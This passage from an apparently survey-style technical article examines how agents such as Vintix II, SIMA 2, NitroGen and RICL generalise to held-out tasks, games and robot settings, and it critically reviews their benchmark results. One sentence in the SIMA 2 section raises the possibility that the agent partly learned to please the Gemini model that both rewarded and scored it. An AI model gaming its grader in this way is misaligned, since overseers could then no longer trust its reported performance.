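| MuJoCo | Parameter: gravity or the thickness of the medium | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Industrial Benchmark | Parameter: setpoints of 80 to 100, after training on 0 to 75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SinerGym | Conditions: mixed weather, after training on hot and cool | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| CityLearn (energy use in buildings) | Conditions: the last two months of the year | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | Map, or the presence of traffic cones | 1.02 | 1.02 |
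| ControlGym (control engineering) | Dynamics: another aircraft, cable or physical equation | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Kinetix | Layout, and sometimes the body | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| HumEnv (a simulated human body) | Goal, such as holding a T-pose | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Meta-World | Goal and objects, same robot arm | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | Goal and objects; one task also has a new format | 0.07 | −0.43 |

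When only a parameter, the conditions, the map or the dynamics change, the agent scores at least 0.78 either way, but it scores at most 0.69 when the goal or the whole scene changes. The high scores also mean different things in different suites.

In MetaDrive, the agent steers and accelerates a car through generated roads and scores 102 per cent, slightly better than the expert. But the older Vintix agent, enlarged to the same size, also scored 102 per cent, with and without expert play. The held-out maps are evidently too easy to distinguish the two methods. Judging by their names, two of the four maps also appear in the training data, one with the cones removed and the other with cones added. The score is good evidence that the agent can drive on unfamiliar roads in a simulator it was trained on, which is similar to playing a new level in Procgen.

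In MuJoCo, a score of 1.00 means that the agent matched an expert whose own performance had dropped. When balancing a pendulum on a moving cart, the expert scored 1,000 in the original environment and 222 in the altered ones, most likely because nobody had retrained it for the new physics. If so, an agent that copied the old expert without adapting to the change would score 1.00.

In ControlGym, an agent can have a near-expert normalised return even when its raw score is far worse than the expert's. In one held-out aircraft task, random actions score −67,000 and the expert scores −0.5, so an agent that scored −670, more than a thousand times worse than the expert, would still have a normalised return of 0.99. Averaging across tasks can also obscure a failure. Starting with an empty context, Vintix II scored −4.5 on the Schrödinger equation task, far worse than random, but the interquartile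 mean for the three held-out tasks was still 0.99. When given expert demonstrations, it solved this task too.

The building-control tasks and the Industrial Benchmark provide better evidence of progress, because the older method did poorly on them. Starting with an empty context, the enlarged Vintix scored 0.04 in SinerGym, 0.01 in CityLearn and 0.42 in the Industrial Benchmark, while Vintix II scored 0.86, 0.78 and 0.98.

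Kinetix is one of the hardest suites for Vintix II, partly because Polubarov and colleagues removed the colours that show which shape to move and which to avoid from the observations. They wanted the agent to infer the goal from its input. The training data also came from just 42 hand-designed levels, whereas Matthews and colleagues had trained their agent on a stream of random scenes. Vintix II solved one of the six held-out levels, a hard one with a robot arm, and did no better than random on another, where it had to control a block with thrusters.

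In HumEnv, the agent also fails at some of its training tasks. Even with expert play, it scores only 0.1 on headstands and 0.2 to 0.3 on some movement tasks. Its scores on new goals are therefore low partly because it never fully learned the suite.

### Why the agent does badly from an empty start

Expert demonstrations make a large difference only in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. In Bi-DexHands, almost all of the improvement comes from the kettle task, where the agent scored −1.0 without demonstrations, much worse than random, and about 0 with them, which is roughly random. It never scored above 0.3 on any held-out task in this suite, and its score for closing a door outward stayed at −1.2.

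Meta-World is the clearer case. The table shows the five held-out tasks, which are the same ones that REGENT faced.

| Held-out task | With expert play | Empty start |
|---|---|---|
| Door locking | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Door unlocking | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hand insertion | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Bin picking | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Box closing | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The average of 0.69 thus combines three tasks that the agent can do almost perfectly with two that it can't do at all.

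Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the agent is good at using information but poor at finding it. The strongest support comes from five training tasks, including pushing a coffee cup and inserting a peg, in which the agent scored 0 from an empty start and 1.0 with expert play. It had learned all five, so it must have had trouble identifying which task it faced.

This is surprising if the model really does posterior sampling, which is meant to explore well. Polubarov and colleagues tested for posterior sampling by showing the model the same state with 0, 10, 100 or 500 transitions of expert play and drawing 100 actions each time. The actions became more alike as the number of transitions grew, as posterior sampling predicts. But any model that learns from demonstrations would probably do the same, and the test used no rewards from the agent's own attempts.

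Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that their model matches posterior sampling exactly, but the proof has conditions that Vintix II doesn't meet. One condition is that the model also receives the current episode's states and actions as a separate input, so that it can stick to one guess about the task. In a corridor where the goal is ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right, posterior sampling picks a side at the start of the episode and reaches that end in ten steps. A model that guesses again at every step moves back and forth, and needs 100 steps on average to reach either end. Vintix II draws each action from new random noise, and nothing in its design ties one draw to the next.

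The other condition is that whoever chose the actions in the training data knew only what had happened so far. The noisy experts behind Vintix II also have inside knowledge of the task, and every action that isn't completely random reflects some of it. A model can therefore learn to treat the actions in its input as hints from an expert. When it starts with an empty input, the actions that follow are its own, and it may mistake its first bad guess for a hint. Both explanations fit the results, but Polubarov and colleagues did not test either.

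Polubarov and colleagues cite two earlier studies for the view that adaptation on this Meta-World split is unrealistic without extra information. All the tasks share one format, which doesn't indicate whether the agent should lock the door or unlock it. The agent can learn this only from the reward, and 45 training tasks may be too few to learn a general way of searching. This is a good reason not to judge in-context reinforcement learning as a whole by the 14 per cent. It is a less convincing explanation for the poor results on the five training tasks, where the right behaviour was already among those the agent had learned.

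### Comparing Vintix II with REGENT

With 25 demonstrations of each held-out Meta-World task, Vintix II scored 8.2 per cent higher than REGENT. Polubarov and colleagues took REGENT's scores from its paper, and the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

One difference is that seven Meta-World experts were retrained, which lowers Vintix II's normalised scores. All seven are for training tasks, so this matters little for the five held-out tasks.

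The difference in goal positions matters more. In REGENT's data, the target moves between episodes. Polubarov and colleagues kept it in one place, so Vintix II was trained on far fewer positions, and they regard this as the harder test. A fixed target may also make the test easier in one respect, because an agent that has found it once can return to the same place, and demonstrations recorded with that target show exactly where to go.

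The averages also don't show that the two models do well on different tasks. REGENT did well in bin picking and box closing, the two tasks where Vintix II scored 0, though REGENT had 100 demonstrations and Vintix II had 25. Vintix II can't use 100 demonstrations because its input fits only about 40 Meta-World episodes. REGENT avoids this limit through retrieval, but Vintix II has the advantage of needing no search or distance measure.

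### Does training on other suites help?

Polubarov and colleagues also ran a comparison missing from most work on generalist agents. They trained a separate model on each of three suites, with the same architecture as the full model and the same amount of data from that suite as the full model had seen. The table gives scores on held-out tasks.

| Suite | One suite, expert play | Ten suites, expert play | One suite, empty start | Ten suites, empty start |
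|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Industrial Benchmark | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SinerGym | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Training on the other nine suites improved results in Meta-World but made almost no difference elsewhere, where the single-suite models were already close to the expert. Meta-World has only five held-out tasks, so the result on one task could account for the whole gain. But the full model also did better on the 45 Meta-World training tasks. Starting from an empty context, it scored 0.85 against the single-suite model's 0.65, a difference too large to come from one task. The shared part of the network seems to learn something from one suite that is useful in another.

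### No encoder for a new format

None of this allows Vintix II to work in a new suite. Its transformer processes vectors of 1,536 numbers. Encoders translate observations into these vectors, and decoders translate the results back into actions. Polubarov and colleagues group tasks that share an observation and action format, and train a separate encoder and decoder for each group on only that group's data.

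Like the older Vintix, Vintix II cannot run the hand-over task in Bi-DexHands because it has no encoder that fits the task's observations. These have 398 numbers, while those of the suite's 15 training tasks have 417 to 446. Vintix II would also lack an encoder for a quadrotor's observations.

In *Vintix*, each observation and action must also have the same meaning for every task in a group. In MuJoCo, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17 observations and six actions, but these refer to different bodies. Otherwise, the software could pass Walker2d's observations through HalfCheetah's encoder, and the transformer would receive a leg angle in place of a different measurement.

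An engineer could add a new encoder and decoder for the quadrotor, but these would start with random weights. The transformer would receive vectors unlike any in its training, and the decoder would turn its output into arbitrary rotor speeds. Expert play in the input wouldn't help, because it has to pass through the same untrained encoder. The new layers would need training on quadrotor data, which is fine-tuning rather than in-context adaptation. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on fixed formats stops current models from transferring to entirely unseen domains.

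The theory has a similar limit. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a mathematical analysis of both recipes, assumes that all environments share the same states, actions and rewards. Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that, over K episodes, their model's total shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK)

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Because the bound grows only with √K, the loss per episode shrinks as the agent practises. C is an upper limit on how much more common any task is in testing than in training. If a task is 100 times as common in testing, C is at least 100. A task that never occurs in training has no finite C, so the bound guarantees nothing for it, and every task in a new suite is of this kind.

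### Policies without a fixed format

Gato, Newt and the Kinetix agent need no separate encoders, so they can accept at least some unfamiliar bodies. Still, Gato needed fine-tuning for new environments, and Newt did poorly on its held-out tasks without fine-tuning. In 2024, Sinii and colleagues extended Algorithm Distillation to action sets of varying size, but Polubarov and colleagues note that such extensions had been demonstrated only on toy and grid-based tasks within a single suite.

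As with JAT's padded lists, the agent can accept the numbers without knowing what they mean. A description of the body can help. If the input labels a number as a knee angle, the agent can apply what it has learned about other knees. But this works only when the new suite has similar parts. Knowledge of joints and limbs doesn't help when the numbers are room temperatures in a warehouse.

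## Unseen video games through one control interface: SIMA 2 and NitroGen

Commercial video games largely avoid the format problem because their developers made them for people. Almost all show a picture on a screen and take input from a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad. An agent that uses the same screen and controls can run in an unfamiliar game without a new encoder or decoder, though it may play badly.

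### One screen and one controller

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plays with a gamepad and was trained on internet videos. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) trains an agent on keyboard-and-mouse play and other material, such as captioned images and recordings of agents writing code.

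| | SIMA 2 | NitroGen | Game-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Recent screen images and an instruction | One image of 256×256 pixels | Recent screen images and an instruction |
| Output | 96 keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements | 16 buttons and four joystick values | Keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements |
| Language model inside | Gemini Flash-Lite | None | Yes, in several versions |
| Recorded play | Mostly human play in ten environments | 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games | Over 20,000 hours from about 500 games |

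Even with a common format, the key that makes a character jump in one game may open a map in another, and the same mouse movement may turn the camera by different amounts. To prepare the model for this, Game-TARS randomized the controls in its training data. For example, it might replace W with X throughout a recording and state in the prompt that X now means "move forward". It also multiplied all the mouse movements in a recording by a random factor, so the model had to infer the sensitivity from the effects of its earlier movements.

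*Lumine* (2025), another agent for open-world games, outputs its mouse movements and key presses as text. The paper's rationale is that language models already capture much of what these operations mean.

### NitroGen: reading button presses from videos

Behaviour cloning needs a record of the player's actions, which most gameplay videos lack. But some players run software that draws a gamepad in a corner of the video and highlights each button as they press it. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of these videos.

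To recover the actions, their software first compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 controller templates and crops the region that matches best. A network then uses pairs of consecutive frames to identify which buttons are pressed and where each joystick is on an 11×11 grid. It learned from 8 million artificial examples, made by drawing gamepads with random inputs over game footage. Compared with true inputs from six games, its button readings were correct in 96 per cent of frames, and its joystick readings had an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

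The researchers covered the on-screen gamepad in the training images so that the agent couldn't read the player's button presses from it. They also kept only stretches of video in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, because an agent trained on all the video did nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours. The games are unevenly represented. Fifteen of them supply more than 1,000 hours each and together account for over a third of the total. Action role-playing games make up 35 per cent of the hours and platformers 18 per cent.

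Removing idle play has a drawback, because waiting is sometimes the right move. Game-TARS kept idle play and changed the loss instead. In its recordings, more than 90 per cent of actions repeat the one before, so a model can score well by copying its last action. Game-TARS therefore gave each new action a weight of 1 in the loss and halved the weight with each repetition. Overall accuracy fell from 59 to 47 per cent, but accuracy on non-repeated actions rose from 12 to 39 per cent, and success in Minecraft combat rose from 15 to 22 per cent.

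To test NitroGen, Magne and colleagues built a wrapper for commercial games. It intercepts the computer's system clock, which most games use to time their physics, and freezes the game until the agent has chosen its next actions. Researchers can therefore use many games without changing their code, but the tests don't measure whether the agent can react in time.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, three in each of ten games. Some involve fighting, some reaching a place, and others a mechanic specific to one game. NitroGen attempted each task five times, and people judged the results. Without fine-tuning, it completed some tasks in platformers, action role-playing games and roguelikes (games with generated levels and frequent deaths). It did about as well in games with generated layouts as in those with fixed ones, so it wasn't relying only on memorised routes.

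However, Magne and colleagues trained this model on their whole dataset, with no game held out, so this was not a test of unseen games. The generated layouts are new levels, like the new mazes in Procgen.

### What "up to 52%" means

Magne and colleagues tested unseen games in a separate experiment, using an action role-playing game and a roguelike viewed from above at an angle. For each game, they pre-trained NitroGen without that game and then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of play from it. They compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data with the same computing budget.

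| Held-out game and task | Data from the new game | Relative gain from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing game, combat | 30 hours | 52% |
| Role-playing game, navigation | 30 hours | 25% |
| Role-playing game, mechanics particular to the game | 30 hours | 5% |
| Role-playing game, average | Several amounts | 25% |
| Roguelike, average | Several amounts | 10% |

These gains are relative to the score of the network trained from scratch, so a gain of 52 per cent could mean a rise from 10 to about 15 per cent of tasks completed, or from 50 to 76 per cent. Both networks also learned from recordings of the new game, so the experiment does not test zero-shot play. Magne and colleagues added "when fine-tuned" to the claim in their abstract for the version they presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026.

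Pre-training helped most with combat and navigation, which are common to many games, and barely helped with mechanics the other games lacked. The smaller gain in the roguelike fits this pattern, as Magne and colleagues note that its style and mechanics are less common in the training videos.

### SIMA 1 and the first held-out games

SIMA 2's predecessor, SIMA 1, could already play in games it had not trained on. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024) trained SIMA 1 by behaviour cloning to carry out short instructions, most of which take less than about ten seconds. It then trained further agents, each with one environment left out, and tested each agent zero-shot on the missing environment.

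These agents could perform actions that work the same way in many games, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour with the left mouse button. They were weaker at skills specific to the new game. In Goat Simulator 3, the held-out agent did about as well as a specialist trained only on that game. This is the cleanest comparison because SIMA 1's image encoders had earlier been trained on some of the other held-out environments but not this one. However, the specialist was a weak baseline because the team had relatively little data for Goat Simulator 3.

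### SIMA 2 on ASKA and Minecraft

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also interprets images. It was trained on human gameplay mixed with Gemini's ordinary training data. A smaller set of examples included reasoning and dialogue written by a larger Gemini model, to connect the agent's reasoning with its actions. The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where software could check success.

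Across the ten training environments, SIMA 2's success rate was roughly double SIMA 1's and close to that of experienced human players. SIMA 2 was still weaker than those players at combat and gathering resources.

The team kept two games out of training for measured tests: ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024, and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 different starting worlds. Nearly all of SIMA 1's successes in ASKA were at basic tasks, such as opening the map, and in Minecraft it could only collect dirt and fight spiders. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher in both games, and it completed 26 of the 50 Minecraft tasks at least once.

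To gauge how hard these tasks are for newcomers, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. With written instructions for the controls, they succeeded on their first attempts about 32 per cent of the time in ASKA and 19 per cent in Minecraft. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a first-time player, but warns against a direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often searched in the wrong places. People also learned the games within two or three tasks, so the team counted only first attempts.

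ASKA is a better test than Minecraft of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game, because Gemini had learned a good deal about Minecraft from the many pictures and guides online before SIMA 2 played it. The team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use this knowledge.

SIMA 2 also played The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. With a person giving it instructions one at a time, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. When the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, it inferred that it had to hold down the left mouse button. Games often teach their controls this way, which helps an agent that can read. NitroGen takes no instructions and has no language model to interpret such prompts.

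### Generated worlds and practice without demonstrations

Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates a world from a text description or an image as the player moves through it. It predicts each new frame from the earlier frames and the player's inputs, without a game engine. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could find its way to named places in lifelike cities and landscapes that Genie 3 generated. These first tests were demonstrations without a success rate, and most of the tasks involved navigation.

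SIMA 2 then practised in new worlds without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task based on the current scene. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on these scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

In ASKA, the team first fixed the list of tasks, so that only the agent changed. SIMA 2 initially scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The same model provided the rewards and scored these results, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly.

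A second experiment is less open to this objection. Gemini chose the training tasks, focusing on things the agent did poorly, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. A person then instructed the trained agent through the game's normal progression. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team repeated the method in Genie 3, where the agent practised in city scenes and was tested in natural ones. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. After practising tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, it became better at finding a red mushroom outdoors. The agent's skills transferred between generated worlds, but the goal in both kinds of scene was usually to find something and walk to it. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announces a successor to Genie 3 that adds sound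 and more advanced physics.

SIMA 2 needs a model to judge its videos because a world that exists only as pictures has no record of what happened. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) avoids this problem by having a coding agent write complete games, tasks, and programs that check whether the player has succeeded. These programs can check exact positions because they have access to the game's internal state. The resulting agent, Script2Play, learned from 150 hours of synthetic play in Minecraft and Roblox, with no human demonstrations. Its zero-shot tests include ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom.

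### The interface or the pre-training?

SIMA 2 has the same basic interface as SIMA 1, so the interface can't explain why SIMA 2 does better in new games. But the two agents differ in their language model, training data and use of reinforcement learning, and the team did not train SIMA 2's network from scratch on the same gameplay for comparison. Other comparisons separate the effects of some of these differences.

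| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| SIMA 1 against specialists trained on one environment each | 67% better on average, in relative terms |
| SIMA 1 with and without pre-trained image encoders | Better with them overall; significant in four of seven environments |
| Gemini Flash-Lite without training on play | 3.2% success in SIMA 2's training environments |
| Gemini Pro without training on play | 7.0% success in the same environments |
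| Game-TARS in Minecraft, with data from other games added | Success rises from 42% to 65% |
| Game-TARS in Minecraft, with image, text and other agents' data added as well | Success rises from 65% to 72% |

Pre-training on language and images is not enough by itself. Both Gemini models had access to the screen and the controls, and the team put considerable effort into their prompts, yet they failed more than 90% of the tasks. Even if they could recognize a campfire, they had not learned to walk to one using a keyboard. These were 2025 models, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

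The main benefit of the interface is that recordings from one game can help with another. Game-TARS compared raw keys and mouse movements with higher-level actions, such as dragging from one point on the screen to another. With little data, an agent using the higher-level actions did better in Minecraft. Raw inputs caught up only after much more training, but they made it possible to add 200 billion tokens from other games, which brought the rise from 42 to 65 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the additional training rather than from the variety of games. Minecraft was also in the training data, so the result shows that other games help with a familiar one.

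Game-TARS also played some unseen games. In a jumping game and a flying game on a website, its best score in at least five attempts beat the best score from a small group of first-time players. As in NitroGen's tests, the software paused the game while the model computed its next action.

Pre-training seems to matter most for recognising things and knowing what to do with them. SIMA 1 had learned what a campfire was in its training games but struggled to find one in ASKA, where campfires looked different. SIMA 2 noticed a shape in the distance, described it as a possible campfire and went to check. This fits the idea that Gemini's knowledge of images explains the difference, though a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

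### A new environment or a new suite?

Commercial games usually differ in rules and art, and often in engine, so by those measures ASKA is a new suite for SIMA 2. But the format of its observations and actions is familiar, as it is with a new Atari game. Commercial games have less in common than Atari games, since no shared console defines what their keys do, but many share conventions, such as a camera that follows the player and turns with the mouse, and objects that respond to a click.

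The results suggest that much of the transfer depends on these conventions. SIMA 1's held-out agents did especially well in WorldLab, a research environment that shares its engine with others in the training set. NitroGen gained most on combat and least on unusual mechanics, and SIMA 2 struggled with ASKA's crafting menu until it had practised. As a test of transfer, an unseen commercial game is therefore more like a distant environment in one very large suite than like a quadrotor simulator that outputs 12 numbers.

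An engineer could draw the quadrotor on a screen and connect its motors to a gamepad, much as Matthews and colleagues rebuilt Hopper in Kinetix. The agent could then try to fly it, but might lack information it needs. NitroGen receives only a single still image, which doesn't show how fast the aircraft is moving or turning.

Code is another general interface. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four language-model agents controlled their players by writing programs for Mineflayer, a library that other people had already written for Minecraft bots. The team killed the game's final boss after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. That is far beyond the short tasks in SIMA 2's Minecraft tests, but the agents depended on Mineflayer, and a newly released game may have no comparable library.

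Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems that play multiple games had not succeeded. He describes playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a paper by Togelius and colleagues sets a stricter standard, under which a general player should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. NitroGen's 30 hours of data are in that range, but they record people who could already play.

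Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* announcement (2025) presents navigation and tool use in games as building blocks for robots. Togelius was open to the idea but noted that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games." Robot arms have no standard control interface like a keyboard, so skills learned on a screen would first have to be translated into joint movements.

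## New manipulation suites: robot models, retrieval and game data

Robot arms differ in their joints, cameras and commands, so an agent that moves into or out of robot manipulation usually faces a new interface as well as new goals. Researchers have tried giving a robot model demonstrations of unfamiliar tasks, training a model on games before it learns to control a robot, and using robot models to choose actions in games. The results depend heavily on how much training each model had in the new setting before the test.

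### How robot models turn instructions into movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that starts from a network pre-trained on images and text. It takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. GEA has a similar design, but most VLAs learn to act from robot recordings alone.

Many experiments use the π0 models from the company Physical Intelligence. These are built on PaliGemma, which combines an image encoder with a small language model. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) puts π0's training data at about 10,000 hours of manipulation, covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations. OpenVLA, another common model, produces actions differently from π0. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from over 900,000 robot demonstrations.

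| Model | How it produces an action |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Predicts one token for each number in the action, chosen from a fixed set of bins, as Gato does |
| π0 | Starts from random numbers and refines them by flow matching, as Vintix II does |
| π0-FAST | Predicts a few tokens that encode a whole series of movements |

π0-FAST's tokens come from the discrete cosine transform, which describes a joint's movement over time as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth movement needs only a few slow waves, so the model can represent it with few tokens. On the robot in the next experiment, one prediction covers 15 steps of eight numbers each (seven joint velocities and the position of the gripper), or one second of movement.

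π0-FAST can control the types of robot in its training data without further training. For a new type, it first needs fine-tuning on some demonstrations.

### RICL: new tasks on a familiar robot

*RICL* uses a version of π0-FAST with extra training on DROID, a large set of recordings that many research labs made with the same equipment, a Franka arm on a movable platform. Sridhar and colleagues, who also built REGENT, wanted this model to learn new tasks from demonstrations in its input, without changing its weights. Ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't give robot models this ability, so the team added a training stage called priming.

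The researchers recorded 400 priming demonstrations, 20 for each of 20 simple tasks, such as moving a cup to the left or putting an orange in a bowl. As in REGENT's training, the model learned to predict the expert's next movements from an input that included similar states from other demonstrations of the same task. Here, each input included four such states. Priming updated the language model's weights but not the image encoder's.

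RICL finds similar states by comparing embeddings of the top camera's image, which it computes with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Each match supplies three camera images, the joint positions and the movements that followed. RICL then combines the closest match's movements with the model's own prediction, applying REGENT's distance rule to each token. The examples make the input about four times as long, but an attempt takes only about a third longer.

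The test had eight tasks. The robot attempted each task ten times, with 20 new demonstrations of it available for retrieval. Six tasks involved objects missing from both DROID and the priming data, including a squeegee, a bagel and a plate for steaming rice cakes. The robot had to grip the plate by its hollows. Two of these six tasks took place at a kitchen sink, with different lighting and camera positions. The remaining two of the eight tasks were pushing down a toaster lever and opening the lower door of a shelf, both rare in DROID.

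| Model | Training on the test task | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST-DROID | None | 2.5% |
| RICL, retrieving from 20 demonstrations | None | 31.25% |
| π0-FAST-DROID, fine-tuned | 20 demonstrations | 31.67% |
| RICL, fine-tuned and still retrieving | 20 demonstrations | 61.67% |

The first two rows correspond to 2 and 25 successes in 80 attempts. Partial success was much more common. The share of attempts that reached at least one checkpoint rose from about 21 to 84 per cent. Without demonstrations, the robot often went for the wrong object, such as a toy duck when the instruction named a Poké Ball. With retrieval, it nearly always approached the right object but could still fail to grip or move it correctly.

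The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of retrieving demonstrations from the effect of priming, because the original model had neither. A fairer baseline would have been a model trained on the 400 priming demonstrations without retrieval. Still, one result suggests that the retrieved demonstrations mattered. With only five to retrieve from, RICL began to behave like the original model, and in one attempt moved an apple instead of the plate.

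The fine-tuning results may not cover the same tasks as the others. Success rates of 31.67 and 61.67 per cent match 19 and 37 successes in 60 attempts, but neither matches a whole number of successes in 80. The results may therefore come from only six of the eight tasks. If so, the near tie between retrieval and fine-tuning is less informative than it looks.

RICL sometimes succeeded with movements that weren't in the demonstrations. In every demonstration with the plate, the gripper dipped into the hollows, but the robot sometimes closed its gripper and pushed the plate from the side. Sridhar and colleagues think the demonstrations drew out skills the model already had. This fits the main limit they report, that RICL rarely learns tasks far beyond those the original model can do, such as a forehand with a tennis racket, which it could not learn. It also can't handle large changes in the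 camera view or scene between the demonstrations and the test.

RICL tests new tasks within a familiar suite, because the robot, cameras and action format were the same as in DROID and the priming stage.

### Moving the method to LIBERO

LIBERO is a suite of simulated household tasks for a Franka Panda arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or turning on a stove. Researchers often report results on four sets of ten tasks. The Spatial set varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goal, and Long has tasks with several stages.

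Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, applied RICL's method to LIBERO. Although DROID and LIBERO both use a Franka arm, the team could not reuse the earlier model unchanged, because DROID's actions have eight numbers and LIBERO's have seven. Liu and colleagues also note that the original model was trained for a different benchmark.

Liu and colleagues started from a version of π0-FAST that Physical Intelligence had already trained on LIBERO. They trained it for another 10,000 steps to use retrieved examples, with 20 demonstrations of each of 20 LIBERO tasks. The 25 test tasks were not among those 20, but they do not specify which LIBERO tasks the starting model had been trained on. The experiment therefore tests, at most, transfer to new tasks in a suite already used to train the model.

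They also dropped any task that the model failed in all ten trial runs with image retrieval. This makes it easier to compare retrieval methods, but it raises the success rate. The 25 tasks come from a set of 50. If the other 25 all failed this check, the average success rate across all 50 would be closer to 20 than 40 per cent.

The model could retrieve from a single collection containing 20 demonstrations of each of the 25 test tasks, so the software had to find both the right task and the right moment within it. In RICL's own tests, every demonstration in the collection showed the right task.

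Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing examples:

- **Image.** RICL's original method, which compares images from the top camera.
- **Image and joints.** The same comparison, with the robot's joint and gripper readings added.
- **Model features.** A comparison of π0-FAST's own internal representation of the image and joints.
- **Random.** Four examples picked from the whole collection by chance.

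Each method had ten attempts at each task, from the same ten starting scenes. The last two columns give the share of retrieved examples that came from the right task.

| Method | Success | 95% confidence interval | Right task, expert states | Right task, robot's own states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 40.0% | 27.2 to 54.0 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Image and joints | 36.8% | 24.0 to 50.0 | 87.9% | 48.9% |
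| Model features | 40.4% | 28.4 to 52.8 | 83.1% | 38.7% |
| Random | 26.0% | 15.6 to 37.6 | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The intervals are wide because results varied a lot from task to task. To calculate them, Liu and colleagues drew 25 tasks at random from the 25 in the test, allowing repeats, and averaged their success rates. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

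Image retrieval beat random retrieval by 14.0 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A test that compared the 250 attempts one by one gave strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.0004). Image retrieval very probably helped on these 25 tasks, but with so few tasks it is less certain that it would help on a different set. Retrieval using the model's own features beat random retrieval by 14.4 points (2.8 to 26.0), and was the only method whose interval excluded zero.

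The 26 per cent success rate for random retrieval is surprisingly high, since only about one example in 25 came from the right task. Much of that success must come from the written instruction and the model's training on LIBERO. Liu and colleagues did not test the model without examples, so it is unclear whether random ones helped, hurt or made no difference.

They had also removed the rule that mixes in the copied action, because it relies on DINOv2 distances and would have favoured image retrieval. Without this rule, REGENT acted like a random agent in unseen environments. The LIBERO model still worked, probably because it had already learned a good deal about the suite.

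### Why retrieval gets worse once the robot moves

The share of retrieved examples that came from the right task fell from 87 to 52 per cent because the software had to match different states. In both measurements, it retrieved four examples at a time. In the first, it looked for examples similar to the states in an expert's recording. In the second, the robot started from the same scenes but moved by itself, and the software had to match the states it reached.

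The drop probably occurs because small errors in copying an expert build up, as they usually do, and take the arm to places where no demonstration of the task matches closely. A demonstration of another task in the same kitchen may then look more similar. If its movements are wrong for the current goal, they can take the arm further off course and make the next match worse. Failed attempts may also lower the average because they spend a long time in such states. Liu and colleagues measured the drop but did not test these explanations.

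Retrieving examples from another task doesn't always hurt performance. In one successful attempt to put milk in a basket, most examples came at first from tasks with tins of soup and tomato sauce, and later from the milk task. The early movements are similar whichever item the robot has to pick up. When the task was to turn on the stove, the software kept retrieving demonstrations of a task that also involved putting a frying pan on it, and the robot succeeded every time.

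The drop is a problem for any check of retrieval that uses only expert recordings. Adding joint positions gave the best matches on such recordings but the lowest success rate of the three methods that used similarity, though the differences in success are too small to rank them. The check that Grachev and colleagues proposed predicted success in LIBERO fairly well, but it also relies on expert states. It could therefore give a good score to a distance measure that works along the expert's path but fails just beside it.

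In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address a related weakness of image retrieval. An arm above a bowl can look much the same just before picking it up and just after putting it down, but its next movement should be different. They trained a network to estimate from a demonstration video how far the robot has got in the task, from 0 to 1. A robot at 0.4 then receives the part of a demonstration closest to 0.4, whatever that part looks like.

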